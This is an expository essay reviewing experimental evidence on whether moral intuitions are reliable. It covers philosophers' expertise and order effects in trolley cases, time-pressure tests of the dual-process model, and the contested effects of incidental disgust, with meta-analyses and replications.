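The philosopher Peter Unger suggested in the 1990s that people would stop objecting to the push in Footbridge if they saw it among several other options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested this on laypeople and expert moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*. In their Six Options case, a train threatens nine people. The bystander can push one person in front of it, drop two people through a trapdoor, redirect other trains in ways that kill three or four people, or let the nine die.

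Extra options raised people's ratings of the push, and the experts were no less susceptible than the laypeople. Kauppinen reports that 32% of the ethicists found pushing the man acceptable when Footbridge came first. When Six Options came first, 49% accepted the push in that case, and 55% then accepted it in Footbridge. This is a large shift in a verdict that hardly changes in most order experiments.

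It is also hard to see what the ethicists could have learned. Kauppinen thinks that the right choice in Six Options is probably to redirect a train so that three workers die as a side effect. If so, the case offers a better alternative to the push, which should make pushing harder to justify. He suspects that the option of dropping two people acts as a decoy that makes pushing one look good by comparison. He adds that ethicists normally refuse to rely on their intuitions about such complicated cases, and instead compare cases that differ in one respect at a time.

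*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports the best result for the expertise defence, from a preregistered online experiment on five biases. One scenario, called Focus, is a trolley case set at sea. A man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The remaining scenarios tested the framing effect from the disease problem (Prospect), mental accounting, the effect of a decoy option, and whether people judge their own acts differently from other people's.

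Across the five scenarios combined, the presentation shifted the judgments of both moral philosophers and laypeople. The shift was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In separate tests of each scenario, only the disease framing significantly affected philosophers. Whether the shark case mentioned saving or killing also significantly affected laypeople. With a more lenient test, three of the five biases appeared in philosophers and four in laypeople. Neither group seemed to judge its own acts differently from other people's, although an earlier experiment had reported such a bias in philosophers.

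In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, a preprint of the same study, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) conclude that philosophers were less biased than laypeople in two scenarios, Focus and Prospect. The advantage in Prospect is statistically secure (p = 0.006), but Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the one in Focus would not survive a correction for five comparisons. They still think it is probably real, partly because other work suggests that the wording does affect laypeople.

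The advantage in Prospect is surprising given the 2015 experiment, in which the same kind of wording moved philosophers' choices by 47 points and other academics' choices by 40. The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with people who also had graduate degrees, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. Some of the advantage might therefore come from years of education rather than philosophy, although the texts and samples also differed in other ways.

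Even a real advantage would be of limited use to someone deciding which intuitions to trust, because nobody could have predicted that experts would resist the wording of the shark case but not the extra options beside Footbridge. The evidence on biases supports Egler and Ross's conclusion in *Philosophical Expertise under the Microscope* (2020) that philosophers should neither accept nor reject the expertise defence wholesale, since philosophical work draws on several kinds of expertise and researchers need to test each separately.

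### Philosophers who publish on trolley cases

A philosophy degree does not make someone an expert on trolley problems, and even the 104 ethics professors in the 2015 experiment must have included many who work on other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman write that they would not expect Judith Thomson or John Martin Fischer, who have both written on these cases, to rate Footbridge and Switch the same in one order and differently in the other. They say their results surprised them, but they are still inclined to believe that order stops mattering at some level of expertise. They have no evidence of this, but their samples contained too few such specialists to test it. Studying these specialists would be difficult because there are few of them and most would recognise the experiment.

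Kauppinen argues that surveys also miss how philosophers work. When Thomson responded to Switch, she was asking whether killing is always worse than letting die, and she had in mind other cases that bore on the same question. Someone filling in an anonymous questionnaire has no theory to test and no reputation to protect, and may just want to finish. On this view, people have expertise with cases only when they are engaged in an argument, so they lack it in an experiment that removes the argument.

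That could be true, but the practice in arguing that sharpens a philosopher's judgment can also bias it. Someone who has defended a principle in print has a reason to judge the next case in its favour. Kauppinen acknowledges this danger and credits Rini with pointing it out. Kauppinen also doubts that anyone can test for this expertise except by reading philosophers' work and assessing their judgments. If so, experiments can neither refute nor support the expertise defence, and a sceptic has no reason to accept it.

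Kauppinen's other argument is that philosophers' verdicts face scrutiny after they form them. Jeff McMahan, for example, gives little weight to his own case of a careful driver who is about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident, because most people's intuitions about it are weak. Other experiments have found that people's weaker and less confident judgments shift most, so this caution should help. Colleagues provide a further check. A philosopher who condemns turning the trolley only because they had just been thinking about Footbridge will soon meet others who disagree and ask for a reason.

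This kind of criticism removes errors peculiar to one person but is much less likely to remove errors that everyone shares. Thomson's readers, for example, all met Loop as a variant of Switch. The consensus about Switch is better supported, since the Göttingen students tended to approve of the action in Switch even when they judged that case alone.

Thomson changed her mind about Switch and defended the change in print, which is nothing like the shifts in these experiments. But her arguments from cases depend on readers who share her verdicts. Most of those readers are philosophers who do not write about trolleys, and they resemble the people in these samples much more than Thomson does.

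## What limits on decision time do to moral judgments

A defender of moral intuitions might want to trust only slow judgments, such as those of a philosopher who has thought about a case for weeks, rather than questionnaire answers given within a minute. Psychologists can test how much speed matters by giving some people a deadline and others none. Both groups read the same description of the case, so neither has seen the extra example that complicates the order experiments.

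Most of the experimenters, however, wanted to test a theory of how people reach moral judgments. The theory makes a definite prediction about how a deadline should affect those judgments.

### A fast reaction and a slow calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed the dual-process model in 2001 to explain why most people approve of the sacrifice in Switch but not in Footbridge. According to the model, a fast, emotional process that produces an alarm-like reaction against harming someone competes with a slower, deliberate process that adds up the lives saved and lost. Most people refuse to shove a man to his death because the thought provokes a strong emotional reaction, but the thought of throwing a switch provokes little or none, so they decide by comparing the number of lives saved and lost.

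Psychologists usually call a refusal in these dilemmas "deontological" and an approval "utilitarian", after the best-known consequentialist theory. The labels can mislead, because someone who refuses to push the man may never have thought about duties or rights.

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) use the model to predict that a deadline will reduce approval of sacrifices that provoke a strong reaction, because people must overcome that reaction before they can approve, and this takes time. Suppose the calculation finishes before the deadline with probability F and, if it finishes, leads the person to approve with probability q. The proportion of people who approve is q × F. If q is 0.5 and a deadline cuts F from 0.9 to 0.6, approval falls from 45% to 30%. The deadline should make little difference in a case like Switch, where there is little reaction to overcome.

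These numbers are only illustrative, because the model does not specify values for F or q. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the model therefore predicts only the direction of the change. They add that a researcher who finds no change can always say that the case failed to trigger the emotional process.

The model similarly predicts that cognitive load, a second task that occupies memory or attention, should interfere with the calculation but not with the emotional reaction. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test in which Greene and his colleagues had 82 people judge dilemmas while searching for digits. The extra task slowed approvals by three quarters of a second and did not slow refusals, which Greene took as support for the model. But people approved just as often with the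 task as without it, so the prediction about what they would decide failed.

Response times are weak evidence. People who approve of pushing the man tend to answer slowly, but rare answers are usually slow whatever their content. When a dilemma divides people about equally, approvals take no longer than refusals. In Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis of 26 experiments, response time did not reliably predict which answer a person would give. A better test is to change the time available and see whether the answers change.

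### Two experiments with opposite results

Suter and Hertwig ran the first direct test, with 67 psychology students at the University of Basel. The students spent about 27 seconds reading each of ten dilemmas and were then asked whether the proposed act was morally right. About half had at most eight seconds to answer, and took less than three on average. The others had to wait three minutes before answering.

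In three of the dilemmas, someone would have to use force on an innocent person as a means of saving others, for example by killing a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. The hurried students refused 52% of the time, and the unhurried students 31%. In the other seven dilemmas, the deadline made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 80 students, replaced the deadline with an instruction to answer quickly or to think carefully, and the result was almost the same.

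This is what the model predicts, although the groups were small and the effect rests on three dilemmas. The model is harder to reconcile with the answers of another 34 students, who spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They refused 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that these students had weighed the cases unconsciously. If so, the extra time changed their answers without deliberate calculation.

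Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger study, with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the main experiment, 1,102 people judged four dilemmas: Switch, Footbridge, Fumes and Lifeboat. In Fumes, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. In Lifeboat, the only way to keep an overloaded boat afloat is to throw out an injured person who will die anyway. Some participants had 35 seconds to read and answer each dilemma, while the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The table gives the percentage of people who approved of each sacrifice.

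| Study and dilemma | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, three dilemmas with force as a means (deadline) | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, the same dilemmas (instructions) | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

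Averaged over the four dilemmas, approval was 48.6% among the hurried and 45.3% among the unhurried, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Tinghög and colleagues conclude that time pressure has no general effect on moral judgment. But hurried people were much more willing to push the man in Footbridge, a statistically significant difference, even though Footbridge is the standard example of a case where time pressure is expected to make people less willing. In Lifeboat, one of the three dilemmas that showed the effect in Basel, approval was slightly lower among the hurried, as predicted.

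Some hurried people may have guessed because they had not finished reading, but guessing cannot explain the whole pattern. Guessing pulls every percentage towards 50%, so it raises approval of an unpopular act. If 29% of the hurried group had guessed, approval of the push would have risen from 15% to 25%. The same amount of guessing would have lowered approval of Switch from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%.

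The hurried groups in the two studies had similar amounts of time, so a generous 35-second limit is unlikely to explain why the results disagree. Hurried students in Basel took about 30 seconds per dilemma, including reading time. The unhurried groups differed more. In Basel they had to wait three minutes after reading, while Tinghög and colleagues let people answer after 35 seconds in total. The smaller gap between their hurried and unhurried groups could have hidden a real effect, but it doesn't explain why judgments about Footbridge shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected.

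Tinghög and colleagues tested whether a deadline could make people less careful by having them choose between a small bowl in which 10% of the jellybeans won a prize and a large bowl in which 9% did. Of the hurried people, 34% chose the large bowl despite its worse odds, compared with 18% of the others. But the time limits were much tighter in this task, where hurried people had 7 seconds to answer and the others had to wait 20 seconds, so the test does not establish that a 35-second limit prevents careful thought about a trolley dilemma.

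The other 311 participants, all students in Sweden, took part in experiments on the effects of mental effort. Some had to ignore words that appeared during a silent video before they judged the dilemmas, and others had to remember seven-digit numbers while judging them. Participants given these tasks approved of 46% of the sacrifices, compared with 51% in the control groups. This small difference is in the predicted direction, but it too could be due to chance.

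### The average effect is close to zero

With single studies pointing in opposite directions, the average over many of them is more informative. A meta-analysis published in 2024 combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. The largest was the experiment in which philosophers and other academics had to reflect for at least 15 seconds. The analysis covered four ways of changing how much people deliberate:

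- cognitive load;
- ego depletion, which means tiring or stressing people before or during the task, for instance through lack of sleep;
- induction, which means prompting people to think carefully or to go with their first reaction;
- time restriction, which includes both deadlines and enforced delays.

On average, people with more opportunity to deliberate approved of the sacrifice slightly more often, as the model predicts. The effect (*g* = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If half of unhurried people approve of an act, an effect of this size would mean that about 47% of hurried people do.

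Time restriction alone accounted for 33 of the 109 separate results, more than any other method. Its average effect did not differ significantly from zero, and neither did the averages for load, depletion and induction. The average for studies that combined several methods was slightly in the wrong direction (*g* = −0.09), although these studies should have produced the clearest support for the model.

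Greene has argued that only personal dilemmas such as Footbridge, in which someone directly inflicts serious harm on another person, fairly test the model. The average was 0.03 for studies that used only personal dilemmas, and 0.05 when these dilemmas were limited to ones that divide people, as he also recommends. Neither average was statistically significant.

The results supported the model better in studies where researchers checked that their method had worked, usually by measuring response times. The average in those studies was 0.11, which was just significant but not significantly different from the average in the other studies. Student samples and European samples each averaged 0.15, though the model doesn't explain why being a student or a European should matter.

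Another objection is that a single yes or no doesn't show why a person refuses. They may feel strongly about harming people, or they may care little about how many survive. Some researchers therefore add cases in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevents, so that concern for outcomes and reluctance to harm both favour refusing. They then compare answers to the two kinds of case to estimate separately how much weight a person gives to each consideration. Across 12 studies using this method, deliberation increased the weight on outcomes by *g* = 0.11, which was again not statistically significant.

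The pooled figures may still be too favourable to the model, because journals are more likely to publish results that support a well-known theory. Without this bias, small studies would scatter fairly evenly on both sides of the average, but hardly any small published studies reported an effect against the model. One standard correction, which fills in the results that seem to be missing, changed the estimate to −0.02. A second gave −0.11, which would be a significant effect opposite to the model's prediction, but this method tends to overcorrect. The safest conclusion is that the average effect is very small or absent.

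In *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen and colleagues analysed 731 effects from 139 studies and found a significant tendency for intuitive thinking to favour refusal. The odds ratio was 1.18 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26), which corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.09, or a fall in approval from 50% to 46%. The two analyses nearly agree about the size of the effect, but the later one has enough data to distinguish it from zero. Publication bias could easily create an effect this small, as the corrections to the 2024 estimate suggest.

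A small average effect could still hide larger ones in particular cases. Trémolière and Bonnefon found in 2014 that cognitive load and time pressure reduced approval of killing one person to save a handful, but made no difference when the killing would save hundreds. This would make sense if people need time to settle a close decision but not an easy one.

Encouraging people to think does not reliably lead them to favour the greater number. In the experiments in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), people who thought about the reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral rules but no more to consequences. On the dual-process model, careful thought should mainly have helped people weigh consequences.

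Time pressure may matter more outside sacrificial dilemmas. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 150 people in China whether they would abandon an important task to help somebody in danger. People chose to help in 34% of the situations with no time limit, 62% with three seconds to choose and 69% with 1.9 seconds.

That gap is more than three standard deviations, so far from the other results in this research that it needs replication. In Zhang and Huang's second experiment, the three-second limit raised the rate of helping a stranger by only 9 points, from 19% to 28%, though it also raised helping for acquaintances and friends. The participants were choosing between their own interests and someone else's, whereas a person who judges Footbridge has nothing to gain either way, so the results of the two kinds of experiment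 could both be correct.

### Intuitions that favour sacrifice

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show how any individual would have answered under the other condition. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) addressed this by asking each person for two answers. People first judged a dilemma under a deadline while keeping a pattern of dots in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then judged it again with no deadline and no dots to remember.

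A person who answers first quickly and then after more thought can refuse both times, approve both times, or change in either direction. If approval depends on a slow calculation that overcomes a fast refusal, we would expect most people who approve in the end to have refused at first.

Bago and De Neys found the opposite. In the vast majority of cases, people who approved after deliberating had already approved in their first, hurried answer.

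People may repeat their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves, which would hide some changes of mind, but that wouldn't explain why so many approved the first time. A defender of the model could reply that comparing five lives with one takes almost no time, so even hurried people managed the calculation. This is quite plausible, but the defender would then have to give up the claim that the calculation is slower than the emotional reaction, and with it the prediction about deadlines.

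People who refuse to sacrifice someone also seem to notice the lives at stake quickly. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), Michał Białek and De Neys compared ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with versions in which refusing also saved more people. People who refused were less confident when refusing meant that more people would die, and this difference remained when they also had to do a demanding memory task. Białek and De Neys conclude that people have intuitions both against harming and in favour of saving the greater number. On this view, the stronger intuition usually determines the judgment.

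In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) extends the criticism to other theories that divide thinking into fast and slow. He finds no good evidence, in moral judgment or elsewhere, that there is a type of answer people cannot reach by intuition.

In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), Guy Kahane makes the related point that approving of the sacrifice is also the less intuitive answer in the usual dilemmas. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether that answer is harder to reach because of its content or because it is counterintuitive. To separate the two, Kahane and his colleagues added cases in which following a rule goes against most people's intuitions, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. Brain scans showed strikingly similar activity when people approved of pushing the man and when they refused to lie, both of which most people find counterintuitive.

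Greene has since accepted that approvals are not reliably slower than refusals, but he keeps the rest of the model and argues that refusals are more emotional and approvals more rational. His main evidence comes from people with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, approve of sacrifices like pushing the man far more often than other people do, while damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. Quinlan and Cohen are not convinced by the brain evidence, because many of the regions involved have several functions and Greene has changed his account of them as new results came in.

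*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) offers another kind of support. Across eight studies, people who reasoned better or preferred to think things through were more likely to approve of the sacrifice. But a difference between people is not evidence of what happens when one person has more time. Good reasoners might have different intuitions, perhaps because they have thought about similar questions before.

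### What speed reveals about error

Even if the effect in Basel is real, a philosopher can attribute it to the deadline and still rely on the answers people gave after three minutes. Philosophers don't build theories on judgments made in three seconds, so discarding those judgments would do moral philosophy little harm.

The philosopher has to assume that extra time improves moral judgment. It often should, because people can reread the case and notice what they missed. But De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against treating deliberate answers as correct by definition. People can also use the time to find excuses. If the people in Zhang and Huang's experiments should have helped, those with unlimited time made worse choices than those with three seconds.

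Anyone who wants to dismiss refusals to push the man in Footbridge because they come from a quick reaction has the same problem. Even if the dual-process model were right about speed, using it against deontological theories would need a reason to think that quick reactions to such cases are less accurate.

The opposite finding, that time makes little or no difference on average, leaves open the possibility that some people's answers depend on the deadline. If ten people in a hundred would approve only when hurried and another ten only when unhurried, the hurried and unhurried groups would have the same approval rate. Two-response studies are more informative here because they follow individuals, and they suggest that most people who approve after thinking would have approved straight away. However, the second answer comes just after the first, so these studies cannot show whether people would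 answer the same way a month later.

Judgments that are stable under time pressure can still change under other influences. The order of the trolley cases still affected the academics who had to wait 15 seconds before judging them. An answer that stays the same at any speed can also be false, as a deeply held prejudice often is.

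## What unrelated disgust does to moral judgments

Since 2005, psychologists have used hypnosis, foul sprays, dirty desks and bitter drinks to test whether disgust from an unrelated source changes moral judgments. The early experiments seemed to show that it does, and philosophers soon used them in arguments against particular moral theories.

Landy and Goodwin (2015) distinguish three hypotheses in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* The elicitation hypothesis is that wrongdoing makes people feel disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust from an unrelated source makes a wrong act seem worse. The moralisation hypothesis is that such disgust is enough to make an innocent act seem wrong. Amplification and moralisation would distort moral judgments and so make them less reliable, but elicitation would not, because a feeling that follows a judgment cannot have distorted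 it.

Whether moral wrongs elicit disgust still matters indirectly, because people are more likely to mistake disgust at a smell for disgust at a bribe if bribes normally disgust them. It is unclear whether they do. Piazza, Landy and colleagues (2017), in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, point out that people use "disgusted" much like "angry" when they talk about cheating or unfairness, but say "grossed out" about blood and vomit. When researchers asked about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, people did not report these reactions to wrongs that involved nothing physically disgusting.

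Experimenters chose disgust because people can feel it without making a moral judgment. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, but disgust at rotten food does not, so an experimenter can induce disgust without suggesting that anyone is to blame. The theory is that people feel slightly sick, mistake this for a reaction to the story they are reading, and conclude that the act in the story is bad.

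### The first experiments

In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt recruited people who were easy to hypnotise. They hypnotised the participants and told half of them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take", and the other half whenever they read "often". The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, including one about a politician who accepts bribes and one about sex between cousins. On average, they rated the acts as more wrong when a story contained their trigger word.

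Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried four other sources of disgust in 2008. Some people made moral judgments in a room that smelled of "fart spray". Others sat at a sticky desk with old food near it, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a film scene in which a drug addict digs through a filthy public toilet. The smell made judgments harsher in general. In the other three experiments, disgust made judgments harsher only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies, for example by noticing at once when their throat gets dry.

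Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported an even larger effect in 2011. They told 57 people that the study was about arm movements. Each person drank water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive, while judging Wheatley and Haidt's six stories. Three people guessed the real purpose and were left out. The remaining 15 who had the bitter drink gave harsher ratings than the water drinkers, with a *d* of 1.09. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 86% of the bitter drinkers were harsher than the average water drinker.

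The table gives the effects as Landy and Goodwin calculated them, with all the undisgusted people in each experiment as the comparison.

| Source of disgust | People | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Memory of a disgusting experience | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film of a filthy toilet | 133 | 0.27 |
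| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

Another reason the dirty desk is weak evidence is that the experimenters' own check did not show that it had disgusted people. Schnall and her colleagues also mention a pilot study in which 43 people put an arm into something gooey and judged no more harshly afterwards. They suggest that people discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. Landy and Goodwin object that this could explain away almost any failure, unless researchers specify beforehand how much disgust is too much. A mouthful of Swedish Bitters is also an obvious source of disgust, yet it had the largest effect in the table.

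### A harsher rating and an unchanged verdict

The best-known evidence for moralisation comes from an innocent story in Wheatley and Haidt's second experiment. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. People marked how wrong his behaviour was on a line from "not at all morally wrong" (0) to "extremely morally wrong" (100). The average was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14 with it. Some people wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something".

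Several philosophers took this to mean that disgusted people condemned Dan. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, replies that an average rating of 14 still looks like a judgment that Dan did nothing wrong. If people call an act wrong once they would rate it above 50, Dan's act was still 36 points short after its rating rose fivefold. If the rating had started at 45, the same rise of about 11 points would have taken it to 56 and reversed the verdict. Whether a shift of a given size changes a verdict depends on how close people already were to the threshold. The threshold of 50 is an assumption, and May doubts that such scales have a true midpoint.

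An average can also hide how individuals responded. According to an earlier draft of Wheatley and Haidt's paper, two people rated Dan's act above 65. May dismisses them as outliers, which seems wrong if the question is about reliability, since a person who condemns Dan because of a hypnotic suggestion has made the kind of error that matters. But two people are too few to show how often disgust has this effect.

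May also notes that the trigger word made a statistically significant difference to judgments of only two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of seven in the second. With so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed real effects in the other stories, but they do not support the common description of the result as a general increase in condemnation.

### Fifty experiments and the missing ones

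Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find in which people felt unrelated disgust before or during a moral judgment. Their 50 experiments on amplification included 19 unpublished ones that they had requested from researchers. The average effect was a *d* of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14 points, disgust adds about 1.5 points. The effect of reading Footbridge before Switch is more than five times as large.

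Even this small average may be too high, because the published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones only 0.03. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.09), but publication bias would produce a gap like this. With 20 people in each of two groups, a result is significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.64, so small experiments published because their results were significant will exaggerate the effect.

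Small published experiments on disgust tended to report larger effects. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with the same method used on the time-pressure experiments, which fills in results that seem to be missing. It added ten experiments and moved the average to −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10). They chose a version of the method that tends to fill in more results than the alternative, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The unpublished experiments are better evidence because their results are known. Three of them, by Baron, Royzman and Goodwin himself, had 995 participants in total and found effects of −0.15, −0.18 and 0.03.

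Landy and Goodwin also think something other than disgust may have inflated the results. People who watch the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict, and people who sit at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter for putting them there, so they would start the task already disapproving of someone. An experiment without this problem would need about 2,600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.11, and none of the 50 experiments had even 400.

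The evidence for moralisation consisted of 13 experiments, with an average of 0.21. The unpublished ones again found less (0.14, not statistically significant).

The average effect also varied with the source of the disgust, from 0.37 for smells and tastes to 0.13 for sights and 0.04 for imagined or remembered experiences. But the figure for smells and tastes comes from only eight results, some from the same experiment, and the bitter drink and the foul spray account for much of it.

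Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who ran the spray and desk experiments, replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*. They accepted the positive average as support but rejected the conclusions Landy and Goodwin drew from it. They proposed that tastes are an especially powerful source of disgust, and that disgust has more effect on people who do not connect it with the moral questions. Landy and Goodwin defended their conclusions in a short reply, *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015). A larger version of the bitter-drink experiment could test both proposals.

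### Eleven repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 replications by teams at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants in total. The teams registered their plans beforehand and used the original stories. The bitter drink did disgust participants, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water and just under 2 for the sweet drink.

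On the 100-point scale, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The pooled differences between the drinks were not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 0.3 in either direction, whereas the effects reported in the original experiment were above 1. Eskine and his colleagues had also suggested that political conservatives were more susceptible. Ghelfi and colleagues found no sign of this, although few conservatives took part.

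A second analysis did find significantly harsher ratings after the bitter drink than after water. The difference was clearest among people who did not know what the study was about (72.4 compared with 67.9), as Schnall and colleagues would expect. But people in this group who had the sweet drink gave an average rating of 72.2. If the difference from water is real, it probably comes from drinking something with a flavour rather than from disgust.

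The experiment could have missed a small effect, because people's ratings of the six stories were not closely correlated, which makes their average a noisy measure of how harsh a person is. Ghelfi and colleagues therefore looked at each story separately, and the bitter drink did not produce harsher ratings than both of the other drinks for any story.

Other large experiments have also found no effect of disgust on moral judgments. One by Johnson and colleagues in 2016 found none even among people who are very attentive to their bodies. This makes it harder to rely on the three 2008 experiments that found effects only in that group.

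Jylkkä and colleagues tested moralisation more directly in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* (2020). In their first experiment, 87 participants judged only morally neutral acts, and in the second, 510 judged both neutral and wrong acts. Disgust made no detectable difference to judgments of either kind of act. They call their evidence for no effect substantial, which by the usual convention means that the results were at least three times as likely if disgust has no effect as if it has one. A factor of three is useful support, but it should not settle the matter for someone who began with a strong opinion.

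Some experiments suggest that other unpleasant or exciting feelings matter as much as disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. Piazza and colleagues describe experiments in which fear, grief and excitement made judgments about as harsh as disgust did. They also describe fast music making judgments harsher than slow music did.

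These results challenge a theory about disgust, but they would not reassure anyone who worries about moral intuitions, because a cold hand is as irrelevant to the wrongness of a bribe as a bad smell is. The better reason for caution is that such findings come from a few experiments, and the early findings about disgust looked just as convincing before researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

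### Why a later average was much larger

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) pooled 101 studies with 18,180 participants, found an average effect of *g* = 0.40, and concluded that the evidence supports the amplification hypothesis. Its figure differs so much from Landy and Goodwin's mainly because the two analyses counted different things.

| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
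|---|---|---|
| Studies | 50 experiments | 101 studies, 49 of them correlational |
| What counts as disgust | Disgust that an experimenter causes | The same, and a person's general tendency to feel disgust |
| Cleanliness without disgust | Left out | Included |
| What counts as a moral outcome | Moral judgments and punishment | Also political and religious attitudes, views of other groups, trust, volunteering and guilt |
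| Unpublished studies | 19 | None |
| Publication bias | Tested and corrected | Tested but not corrected |
| Average effect | 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | 0.40 |

The correlational studies make the most difference. In most of them, researchers measured how easily people feel disgust in general and compared this with their moral opinions, without inducing disgust. The studies of this general tendency had an average effect of 0.54, compared with 0.30 for the studies of disgust at the time of the judgment.

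A correlation between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge does not show that a bad smell changes anyone's judgment. Landy and Goodwin point out that harsh people may feel disgust more often because they notice other people's poor hygiene, and that conservative politics may be associated with both disgust and severity. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017), Landy and Piazza found that easily disgusted people also give more extreme ratings of competence and of paintings, and that sensitivity to many other feelings predicts moral judgments. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* objects more generally to inferring the effects of a passing emotion from those of an emotional disposition.

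The 0.30 for disgust felt at the time is still well above 0.11, but the studies behind it are also mixed. Of the 101 studies, 49 were correlational and only 40 measured a general tendency, so at least nine of the other 61 must be correlational. Salvo and colleagues give separate averages by method for 45 studies: 0.41 for the 17 that used smells, tastes, sights and other sensory methods, 0.05 for the seven that used dirty or polluted surroundings, and 0.00 for the 21 that used cleaning or cleanliness. A simple average over these 45 is about 0.16, almost the same as Landy and Goodwin's 0.17 for published experiments. This rough calculation suggests that the two reviews agree fairly well about published experiments.

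Salvo and colleagues also made choices that could raise the average. When a study had several comparison groups, they kept the most neutral one, whereas Landy and Goodwin usually combined them. When a study covered several kinds of wrongdoing, Salvo and colleagues chose one based partly on their theory, which links disgust to broken rules more than to harm.

Their tests found no publication bias in the full set of studies, but mixing the two kinds of study weakens such tests. The tests look for an excess of large effects among small studies, which large studies with large effects could conceal. Studies of a general tendency had about 279 participants each and large effects, while the others had about 115 participants each and smaller effects. Salvo and colleagues list the lack of unpublished studies as a limitation.

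Their results do suggest that disgust may distort judgments of people. The effect was largest (0.68) when both the disgust and the moral judgment were directed at others, and absent (−0.03) when the disgust had no particular target. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) concerns a similar association. Thinking worse of someone's character because of their appearance is a serious prejudice, but it is different from judging an act more harshly because the room smells. Landy's own introduction to the debate, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), still treats the conflicting findings as something to reconcile.

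### Clean hands and philosophers

If disgust makes people judge more harshly, washing might reduce the effect. In 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey showed 43 people the toilet scene and reported that those who washed their hands afterwards judged wrongdoing less severely. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the experiment in 2014 with 126 people and found no difference, although they had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

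Schnall objected that too many of the new ratings were already near the top of the scale, leaving no room for harsher judgments. Such a ceiling effect can hide a real difference. Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, argues that the data show no ceiling effect.

In experiments that don't involve disgust, people who feel clean have mostly judged others more harshly. Psychologists explain this by saying that people who feel pure want to stay apart from wrongdoers. Washing could still make judgments milder in one situation, by removing a feeling of disgust, and harsher in another, by improving a person's opinion of themselves. But because there are explanations for both effects, almost any result can seem to support a link between cleanliness and moral judgment.

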